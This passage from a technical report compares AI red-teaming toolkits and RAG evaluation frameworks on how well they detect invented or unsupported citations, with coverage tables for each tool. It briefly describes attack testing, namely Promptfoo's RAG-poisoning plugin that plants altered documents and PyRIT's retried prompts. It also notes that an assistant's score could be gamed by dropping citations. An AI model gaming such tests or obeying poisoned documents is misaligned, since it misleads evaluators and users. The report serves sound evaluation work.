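| Handbook supplied to the judge | Uncertain | Still passes |

The first answer does what the prompt asked and is right in every detail. The second is wrong by 15 days.

The first answer might pass if the judge had the handbook. In some set-ups Promptfoo lets the tester insert documents into the prompt, and the judge receives the full prompt, so it could confirm that section 4.2 exists and that the quotation is exact. It could then rule out one concern in the published evaluation questions, that the answer cites documents that "may not exist". But the four grounds for failure have no exception for real documents, so a judge that applies them strictly will still fail the answer, while another may pass it. In December 2025 yash2998chhabria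 (2025), a contributor to Promptfoo, proposed instructing the judge to evaluate only the text of the answer, to stop complicated attack prompts from causing false failures. A judge with that instruction may also give less weight to documents in the prompt.

The handbook doesn't affect the second verdict, because no ground for failure covers a false statement without a citation.

If the judge applies the criteria literally, it will fail correct and invented citations equally often when they are equally specific. The catch rate would then equal the false-flag rate, and the correction formula from the section on measuring the checker would divide by zero. The plugin's results could not be used to estimate the share of invented citations, however many tests were run. A developer could also improve the score by making the assistant stop citing its sources.

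AA-Briefcase, the test of office work mentioned earlier, has the opposite problem, since it rewards specific citations. Neither test includes looking up the source.

The plugin's criteria still give the right verdict when the target has no document on the subject, because any specific citation must then be invented. The plugin therefore suits tests that ask about policies that don't exist, or that run with the documents disconnected. For a working RAG system, the tester can give Promptfoo written guidance, which overrides the plugin's own criteria where the two conflict. The guidance could instruct the judge to pass a citation if the section and the quoted words appear in the supplied documents, and to fail any answer that contradicts those documents, hedged or not. With that guidance and the handbook, the judge should get both verdicts in the example right.

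The tester has to measure whether they do. Promptfoo's *Preventing False Positives* attributes most wrong verdicts to missing context and recommends a fuller description of the target, example verdicts and manual corrections. It uses "false positive" both for bad answers that pass and for good answers that fail. A tester should count these separately, because bad answers that pass lower the catch rate, while good answers that fail raise the false-flag rate.

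The plugin for RAG poisoning comes closer to a source-use check, though its purpose is to test whether an attacker could control the answers by planting altered documents in the target's collection. The tester describes the outcome to expect if the attack works. If the alteration is harmless, such as changing 25 days of leave to 31, this is the same experiment as altering the year on page 1. The command that alters the documents sends their full text to a remote service, so a hospital or law firm should make the changes by hand.

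### PyRIT, DeepTeam and Giskard

PyRIT is Microsoft's framework for security teams that write their own tests. The Cloud Security Alliance's review, *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (June 2026), describes its parts: sets of prompts, connections to targets, programs that run the attack, scorers and a log of every exchange. PyRIT has no official library of attacks, so users have to supply their own prompts. The reviewers used a language model to score answers, either as yes or no or on a scale from 1 to 5. The tester defines failure in the scoring instructions. The review mentions hallucination only among further areas to consider, as a test of whether deceptive input makes an agent act on something false.

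PyRIT can also rewrite a prompt and try again when the target doesn't produce the output the tester is looking for. This helps find weaknesses, but it makes the reported success rate depend on the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a false claim, ten independent attempts have about a 40% chance of producing at least one.

DeepTeam, from the company Confident AI, uses language models to generate attacks and to evaluate the answers. Confident AI explains that DeepTeam generates the attacks during the test from a list of weaknesses, without a prepared set of prompts. The pass rate is the share of answers that score 1. The misinformation test covers three types, which Confident AI's *Misinformation* describes as factual inaccuracies, unsupported claims and misrepresented expertise.

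If the same model writes the question and judges the answer, a fact it has learned wrongly will affect both, and the target will fail for answering correctly. Generating new prompts for each run also makes it hard to tell whether a change in the pass rate comes from the target or from the prompts. Saving and reusing the first run's prompts avoids this second problem.

Giskard, an open-source testing library, has two scans. Its vulnerability scan includes direct attacks of up to three conversation turns, and misinformation is one category of these attacks. According to Giskard's *Scan Vulnerabilities*, a second model judges each reply. For direct attacks, this model compares the reply with a written rule.

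The quality scan is more relevant to citations. The tester supplies documents, which Giskard uses to generate questions and check the answers. Giskard's *How the Scan Works* explains that an answer counts as a hallucination if the documents don't support it. Of the tests in these five toolkits, this is the closest to a support check.

However, the quality scan compares the answer with the whole collection, not with the source the answer cites. Suppose the collection consists of page 1 and a second page, which names Ada Finch as the architect. The answer about the Harrow Street library cites page 1 for the architect, and the scan could accept the claim because the second page supports it. The scan could also accept 1912 as the opening year, since page 1 gives that year. If the collection contained only page 1, the scan would count the true statement about the architect as a hallucination.

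Giskard's scan tags each test by the part of the system it targets (the model, the retrieval or the conversation history), which helps a developer find the fault. A fixed starting number for the random choices makes the generated tests reproducible. The documentation warns that "the judge can be wrong" and advises users to review the failures, but the judge can also pass a bad answer, so users should review some of the passes too.

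### What BlackIce's hallucination coverage rests on

*BLACKICE* (Kaplan, Warnecke and Archibald, 2025) presents Databricks' ready-made installation of 14 testing tools, including garak, Promptfoo, PyRIT and Giskard. It saves security teams from having to make the tools work side by side themselves. The paper reports "comprehensive coverage" of several areas, including hallucination detection.

The basis for this is one table row, which matches "Hallucination stress-testing and detection" with an entry in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and another in Databricks' own list of risks. The row doesn't list the tool that does the detecting. In the text, the only tool that Kaplan and colleagues say tests for hallucinations is garak, which they describe as using predefined sets of prompts. They don't report how many hallucinations any of the tools caught.

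The only hallucination tests the paper documents are garak's probes, which have the limits described above. BlackIce also installs a fixed version of each tool, so an installation built in 2025 lacks Promptfoo's source-attribution plugin. A reader who sees "hallucination detection" in a feature list should ask which test it refers to and what the scorer compares the answer with.

### What an extension would require

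Criticising security tools for failing to measure factual accuracy may seem unfair, since their developers don't present them as substitutes for a fact-check and one reproducible failure is often enough to justify a repair. The package test shows how well the approach can work when the security question is also a factual one. Users can also extend the tools. garak accepts new probes and detectors, Giskard accepts custom test generators, and PyRIT leaves nearly everything to the user.

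This defence is sound for the tools themselves, but weaker for a company that runs one of them and reports that it has tested its assistant for misinformation. garak labels its false-assertion, snowball and package tests with the misinformation entry in a list of risks by OWASP, a software security foundation. That entry, *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, covers factual inaccuracies and unsupported claims in general, so a report organised by OWASP's list can make a few narrow tests look like coverage of the whole subject.

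To test citations properly, someone would have to add:

- a sample of real users' questions, along with some that have no answer;
- a connector that returns the links and retrieved passages as well as the text of the answer;
- a step that splits the answer into claims and attaches each citation to its claim;
- scorers that look up references, fetch the cited pages and search for other evidence;
- human labels to measure how often those scorers are wrong.

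The connector is easy to overlook. If it passes on only the text, the links behind the words may be lost before scoring begins.

Some toolkits are also poorly suited to checking an answer claim by claim. A garak detector gives each answer one score from 0 to 1, or no score. An answer with 20 claims would need 20 verdicts for each check, so the detector would have to save them separately and combine them into one score for garak's report. Returning no score is useful when a page fails to load.

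Promptfoo's developer standards allow a plugin to pass extra information to the judge, which could include the text of the cited page. Outside the red-team plugins, Promptfoo's ordinary evaluation functions already include a judge that can search the web (Promptfoo, *Model-graded metrics*). An example in Giskard (2026) shows that a check in Giskard can be a short Python function that reads the record of the conversation. Such a function could request each link without a judge model.

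After these additions, the toolkit itself would mainly provide the connection to the target, the repeated runs and the logs. These save work, but they aren't the difficult part of checking a citation.

### Coverage by toolkit

In the table, "partial" means a test covers only certain kinds of claim, leaves the verdict to a judge model that doesn't look anything up, or needs adapting for this purpose. "To be added" means the documented tests don't include the check. The version numbers are from Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), except garak's, which is newer. Some of the documentation is older than the version listed, so a tester should look for recent changes before relying on an entry.

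| | garak | Promptfoo (red-team plugins) | PyRIT | DeepTeam | Giskard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim splitting | To be added | To be added | To be added | To be added | To be added |
| Existence check | Built in, for software packages only | To be added | To be added | To be added | To be added |
| Support check | To be added | To be added | To be added | To be added | Partial (whole collection, not the cited source) |
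| Source-use check | To be added | Partial (altered documents) | To be added | To be added | To be added |
| Accuracy check | Partial (preset false claims and questions) | Partial (judge without lookup) | To be added | Partial (judge model) | Partial (judge with a written rule) |
| Checker validation | Partial (accuracy figure for one detector) | To be added | To be added | To be added | To be added |
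| Version | 0.18.0 | 0.125.1 | 1.1.0 | 1.0.9 | giskard-agents 1.0.6 |
| Date of documentation | December 2026 | June 2026 (source-attribution plugin) | June 2026 (outside review) | May 2025 (misinformation test) | Undated; current in December 2026 |

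## What evaluation frameworks and official guidance cover

Red-teaming toolkits search for prompts that make a system fail. Evaluation frameworks score a system on a chosen set of questions, so developers can rerun the same questions after every change and compare the scores. Many frameworks split answers into claims and compare each claim with a text, but that text is usually everything the system retrieved rather than the page the answer cites.

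### Faithfulness to the retrieved text

Ragas is an open-source library for testing RAG systems, and its best-known metric is faithfulness. According to Ragas' *Faithfulness*, a judge model first lists the claims in the answer and then decides whether each can be inferred from the retrieved text. The score is

Faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

In one example, the retrieved text describes Einstein as German-born and gives his date of birth as 14 March 1879. The answer gives his birthplace as Germany and his date of birth as 20 March 1879. The text supports the country but not the date, so the score is 0.5.

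Suppose the library assistant retrieved the two pages from the Giskard example (page 1 and a page that names Ada Finch as the architect) and gave the same answer as before. The table also includes DeepEval, a similar software library with a more lenient rule.

| Claim | Ragas: retrieved text supports it | DeepEval: retrieved text doesn't contradict it | Its own citation supports it | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
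| The library opened in 1912 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ada Finch designed it | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| It draws 40,000 visitors a year | No | Yes | No | Undetermined |
| Score | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.33 | |

Like Giskard's scan, Ragas does not detect the false year or the bad citation for the architect. Its score would rise to 1.00 if the assistant left out the visitor figure.

Some developers acknowledge this limit. LatticeFlow AI's *RAG Faithfulness* explains that its metric measures only how the response relates to the retrieved references. TruLens' *The RAG Triad* scores whether the retrieved text is relevant to the question, whether it supports the claims in the answer ("groundedness"), and whether the answer addresses the question. It describes a system that does well on all three as "hallucination free up to the limit of its knowledge base".

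TruLens's further inference, that the answers are accurate if the database contains only accurate information, is too strong. An answer that mixes accurate pages about two libraries on different Harrow Streets could be false even though each of its claims is supported. The inference also assumes that the checker makes no mistakes, but a judge model computes all three scores, according to Snowflake's *Eval-Guided Optimization of LLM Judges for the RAG Triad*.

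The judge may also fill gaps in the retrieved text with its own knowledge. In another Ragas example, the answer gives the date of the first Super Bowl, while the retrieved text describes "The First AFL–NFL World Championship Game" and never mentions the Super Bowl. The answer still scores 1.0, because the judge treats the two as the same game.

### Supported, or only not contradicted

DeepEval's documentation gives two conflicting rules for when a claim passes. In describing the calculation, *Faithfulness* counts a claim as truthful if it does not contradict the retrieved text, but the answers to common questions on the same page require the text to support the claim. The difference is large for invented details, because a page rarely contradicts something it doesn't mention. Under the first rule, a system that retrieved a page about football would get a perfect score for the whole library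 answer. A tester can run that case to find out which rule the judge applies.

DeepEval can also replace the judge model with Jev, one of the decision models described earlier. In this mode Jev answers three questions: whether the text supports every claim, whether no claim contradicts the text, and how much of the answer the text supports. The first has a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 1. Take an answer with 20 claims, of which the retrieved text supports 19 and doesn't mention the last. If Jev gets everything right and is certain of it, the score is

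(2 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 0.95) / 4 = 0.49

Ragas would score the same answer 0.95, and DeepEval's default mode, under the first rule, would score it 1.00. DeepEval's default pass mark is 0.5, so the answer passes easily in the default mode and just fails in the other. Scores from tests run in different modes therefore aren't comparable.

By default, DeepEval counts ambiguous claims as faithful. Anyone testing citations should change this setting. Another optional setting limits how many facts the judge takes from the retrieved text. If the limit excludes the sentence with the opening date, the judge has no fact to check a wrong date against.

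Developers can also replace the prompts, but they should read the sample prompt before copying it. Its example sentence is "CNN claims that the sun is 3 times smaller than earth", and the correct output is an empty list of claims. An extractor given this example may skip statements that name their source in the sentence, which a citation test needs to keep.

DeepEval's page attributes a low score to the model that writes the answer, not to the search. This can be misleading, because if the search misses the right page, the model may fill the gap from memory, which lowers the score. TruLens's relevance score helps distinguish search failures from model failures.

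### Turning faithfulness into a support check

These metrics can check a citation if the tester changes the inputs. The tester splits the answer into claims and runs the metric once per claim, replacing the retrieved text with the text of the cited page. The claim about Ada Finch then fails because page 1 doesn't mention her. The text should come from a fresh download of the whole cited page, not from the passage the system retrieved.

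Promptfoo, whose red-team plugins the previous section covered, also has an ordinary test, or assertion, that measures faithfulness. Its documentation shows how to extract the text that the answer is checked against from the system's own response, for example from a list of citations. This is convenient but can miss errors in two ways. Joining all the citations into one text loses the link between each claim and its source, so a claim that cites page 1 could again pass because page 2 supports it. And if the model wrote the extracts itself, an invented claim will pass when the model has also invented an extract to support it, so the extracts have to come from the search program or the web.

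An answer can meet Promptfoo's default pass mark for faithfulness with half of its claims unsupported. *Context faithfulness* gives the example of a text that names Paris as the capital of France and an answer that adds a population of 2.2 million, which scores 0.5. That page lists a default pass mark of 0, while Promptfoo's general page on such metrics lists 0.5, and the answer passes under either one.

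### Metrics for quotations and citations

Ragas' *Quoted spans metric* describes a separate metric for direct quotations. A program finds the quoted phrases in an answer and searches for them word for word in the retrieved text, ignoring differences in capitals and spacing. This kind of search would have exposed most of the wrong page references that GPT-5 missed in Verma's legal test. It doesn't need a judge model, so there is no risk of one accepting a page on the wrong subject.

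But the program searches all the retrieved passages, so a real quotation passes even when the answer attributes it to the wrong document. It also skips quotations of fewer than three words. A quotation can pass without its qualifier, as when an answer quotes a three-word phrase containing "reduces mortality" from a sentence that goes on to limit the finding to men over 70.

In the newer version of the function, an answer without quotations scores 1.0 because there is nothing to verify. The older version gives 0.0 if no answer in a test contains a quotation. Upgrading the library could therefore raise a system's score from 0.0 to 1.0 even if its answers stay the same. The number of quotations should always appear next to the score.

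LatticeFlow AI's *RAG Citation Quality* describes the only metric among these that scores the citations themselves. For each question, the tester lists the documents and passages that a good answer should cite. The program then calculates the share of listed items that the answer cites and the share of the answer's citations that are on the list, separately for documents and passages.

Scoring citations at both the document and passage levels catches a mistake that a document check alone would miss. In one example, the answer correctly states that resigning requires four weeks' notice and cites the employment contract, but the cited passage is about probation and severance. The document scores are therefore 1.0, while the passage scores are 0.

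However, the metric compares citations only with an answer key, not with the claims. An answer that gave ten weeks' notice and cited the right passage would get full marks on every score. A passage that the tester hadn't thought of would count as wrong, even if it supported the claim. The scoring guide describes a precision of 0.5 as "frequent hallucinated citations", but a citation outside the key may be real and useful. The method suits a fixed collection, such as company policies, where the tester can list all the acceptable passages, which is impossible on the open web.

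The default matching rule is also lenient. It compares overlapping runs of words and measures the overlap relative to the shorter passage, so a one-sentence citation can match a long reference passage. If the tester leaves a reference passage empty, any citation of that document counts as a match.

### Comparing answers with a reference or the web

Promptfoo's "factuality" assertion compares an answer with a reference statement that the tester writes. A judge model places the answer in one of five categories. Four of them pass by default, and only disagreement with the reference fails. One of the passing categories is "superset", an answer that contains everything in the reference and more. If the reference is "Ada Finch designed the Harrow Street library", an answer that states this and adds an invented visitor figure is a superset, so it passes. The tester can make supersets fail, but then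 answers with correct extra details fail too.

Promptfoo can also use a model to grade its own answers without the tester noticing. This happens when the tester sets the model under test as the default for a whole group of tests and doesn't choose a judge, and it risks the self-preference described earlier.

Another assertion, "search-rubric", gives the judge model access to web search, so it can check accuracy against outside evidence. D'Angelo, Promptfoo's chief technology officer, explains how it works in *Real-Time Fact Checking for LLM Outputs*. The tester writes a rubric, such as "names the current chief executive of Microsoft", and the judge receives it with the answer. The judge decides whether to search, then returns a verdict, a score and a reason.

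The judge decides whether to search. Its instructions call for a search when the rubric concerns current prices or weather, the latest software versions, or news. A library's opening year is not in these categories, so the judge may well rely on memory. A tester who wants evidence for an old fact can require a search in the rubric and check the log to confirm it took place.

The verdict covers only what is in the rubric, which may not be the whole answer. One example rubric lists the citation, year and main holding of *Miranda v. Arizona*, the US case on the right to remain silent. An answer that got these right and then invented a second case could still pass. To check every claim, the tester would have to generate a rubric for each one.

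D'Angelo also treats abstention as a failure. A model without web access that declines to give today's share price scores no better than one that makes up a figure. Kalai and colleagues argue that this kind of scoring leads models to guess. Another of Promptfoo's examples passes a model only if it admits that it can't give the current weather. Either rule can be right, depending on the product, but whoever writes the test should choose between them deliberately.

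Searches cost roughly $5 to $35 per 1,000 in November 2025. With one search per claim, a report of 300 claims would cost about $1.50 to $10.50 in search fees, plus the judge model's tokens. The research agents described earlier cost far more, since they read many pages for each claim. Grading with search usually added two to five seconds per assertion. Promptfoo can also reuse saved verdicts in later runs, which is useful while writing the tests, but a saved verdict on a current fact goes out of date.

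*Benchmark runners* give public question sets to many models under the same conditions. Two well-known ones are Inspect Evals, which runs on software from the UK's AI Security Institute, and Stanford University's HELM. Both have included TruthfulQA, a 2021 test of common misconceptions, and DeepEval offers it too. Such tests measure accuracy but don't check citations. A high score is also weak evidence that a company's own assistant is accurate, because the assistant may use different instructions and documents.

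### Official guidance

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) has a profile for generative AI, AI 600-1, which uses the term "confabulation" for false content that a system presents with confidence. The definition also covers output that departs from the prompt or other input, or that contradicts the system's earlier output. An invented reference clearly fits this definition, but a true claim with a citation that doesn't support it, like the one about Ada Finch, is harder to classify.

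The NIST profile suggests, among other actions, reviewing and verifying the sources and citations in a system's output, both before release and during later monitoring. It doesn't specify a procedure, a pass mark or a tool for doing this. NIST wrote the profile under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Following it was always voluntary, so the revocation didn't remove any duty.

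OWASP's misinformation entry is more like advice for developers than a test. It recommends cross-checking output against trusted outside sources and having people check important facts, but it doesn't specify how many answers to check or how to score them.

Singapore's guidance is much more practical. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (version 1.0, January 2026), a voluntary guide from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), draws on tests by more than 30 companies. It covers five risks, the first of which is hallucination and inaccuracy. The AI Verify Foundation develops Project Moonshot, the software that accompanies the kit. The foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* still describes an earlier draft with four risks, so testers should follow the kit itself.

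The kit gives two procedures. If the tester has an expected answer, a checker compares the system's answer with it. For long answers, IMDA recommends splitting the text into claims and calculating factual precision and a second score:

Completeness = accurate claims in the answer / all claims in the expected answer

This formula needs a cap, like the recall in F1@K. If the expected answer has four claims and the system gives six accurate ones, completeness comes to 150%. It is safer to count how many of the expected claims appear in the answer.

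For short answers, the kit also lists measures of word overlap, with the warning that they penalise valid paraphrases. False answers can also score highly on these measures. "The Harrow Street library opened in 1912" would score 86% despite the wrong year, because it shares six of its seven words with the correct sentence.

If there is no expected answer, the tester checks whether the retrieved text supports the claims. The kit recommends tools for this, including DeepEval's faithfulness metric, which it describes as classifying whether each claim is truthful "based on the retrieved information". A tester who uses this metric therefore has to decide whether unsupported claims pass. Neither procedure involves tracing a citation to its source.

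The kit includes KnowOrNot, a tool from Singapore's Government Technology Agency that comes close to a source-use check. It builds questions from a collection of documents, then removes the relevant information piece by piece and records whether the model still answers. It is meant to test whether a model abstains when it should, but it works like the deletion test described earlier.

Official catalogues also spread the standard metrics. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* repeats the faithfulness formula and relates it to transparency and explainability, but a high faithfulness score doesn't show where an answer came from.

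### Setting a pass mark

IMDA's kit doesn't set a general pass mark, because a medical chatbot needs a stricter one than an app that writes poems. It advises each organisation to choose its own before the test, so that the results don't influence the choice. For severe or irreversible harm, the kit suggests allowing no failures in the test. Otherwise, a tester can compare the system with human performance, similar products or its own previous version. The kit also allows the pass mark to be lowered after the test if there is a good reason, such as a later safeguard that catches the errors.

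One of its examples is Litmus, a government testing service that by default requires 95% of responses to be safe. If an organisation required the same percentage of citations to be supported, a checker that wrongly flags 10% of sound citations would fail even a system whose citations were all sound. A checker that never flags a sound citation but misses half of the faulty ones would pass a system with 10% faulty citations.

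A pass mark therefore makes sense only if the tester corrects the measured rate for the checker's errors. If 190 of 200 independent citations pass, the measured rate is 95%, but the margin of error is about three points, so the true rate could easily be lower. A careful rule would also require the lower end of that range, about 92%, to reach the pass mark.

### Can a tester combine the existing tools?

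Tools already exist for most of the steps in checking AI-generated text. A tester could use Ragas to split answers, urlhealth to look up links, a faithfulness metric to compare answers with the cited pages, and a judge with web search to check accuracy. This combination is probably enough for a developer whose assistant answers from a fixed set of company documents to tell whether a new version is worse than the last. The documents are known, the developer can see which passages the system retrieved, and the checkers' errors affect both versions to a similar degree.

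Testing the checker alone is a poor basis for a published error rate, because the earlier tools also miss faults. Suppose that the extractor keeps 95% of the faulty claims, the program downloads the right page for 90% of those, and the checker catches 80% of the faults it receives. Together they catch 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 68%, but a test of the checker alone would give 80%. The tester needs human labels that cover the whole chain, from the original answers to the final output.

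The case studies in the Singapore kit also combine automatic scores with human work. For GPT-Legal, which summarises Singapore court judgments, the developers measured word overlap, used a version of FActScore to compare each sentence with the judgment, and then had people evaluate the summaries to catch subtler errors. In another test, the company Resaro used 400 samples to check summaries of money-laundering alerts. It used language models to extract the facts but needed a semi-automated process to establish the right answers.

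Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) found in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* that judge models were commonly the metric closest to human judgment. This supports using them, but the closest metric can still differ greatly from human judgment. In the comparison by Goo and colleagues, for example, Ragas wrongly rejected most of the supported claims.

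Tests of source use and checks against live-web evidence can be partly automated. A developer can write a script that alters documents and reruns the questions, but someone outside the company usually can't. A program can search the web for each claim, but a person still has to settle conflicts between sources and decide what counts as independent evidence. Validating a checker is still largely manual, and will need human labels however good the judge models become.

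### Coverage by framework

"Partial" and "to be added" mean the same as in the table of toolkits. The entries cover the metrics and procedures described above, and some of these libraries have other features that a tester could adapt.

| | Ragas | DeepEval | TruLens (RAG triad) | Promptfoo (ordinary assertions) | LatticeFlow AI (citation metric) | Singapore starter kit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
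| Claim splitting | Built in | Built in | Built in | Built in, for faithfulness | To be added | Procedure given |
| Existence check | To be added | To be added | To be added | Partial (judge with search, if the rubric asks for it) | Partial (list of expected documents) | To be added |
| Support check | Partial (retrieved text; word search for quotations) | Partial (retrieved text; may pass claims it doesn't mention) | Partial (retrieved text) | Partial (retrieved text, or cited text if the tester extracts it) | Partial (expected passages, not the claims) | Partial (retrieved text) |
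| Source-use check | To be added | To be added | To be added | To be added | To be added | Partial (KnowOrNot removes information) |
| Accuracy check | To be added | Partial (public benchmarks) | To be added | Partial (reference statement, or judge with search) | To be added | Partial (expected answers) |
| Checker validation | To be added | To be added | To be added | To be added | To be added | Partial (advice on choosing a checker) |
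| Version or date | Undated | 2026 | Undated | 2026 | Undated | 1.0, January 2026 |
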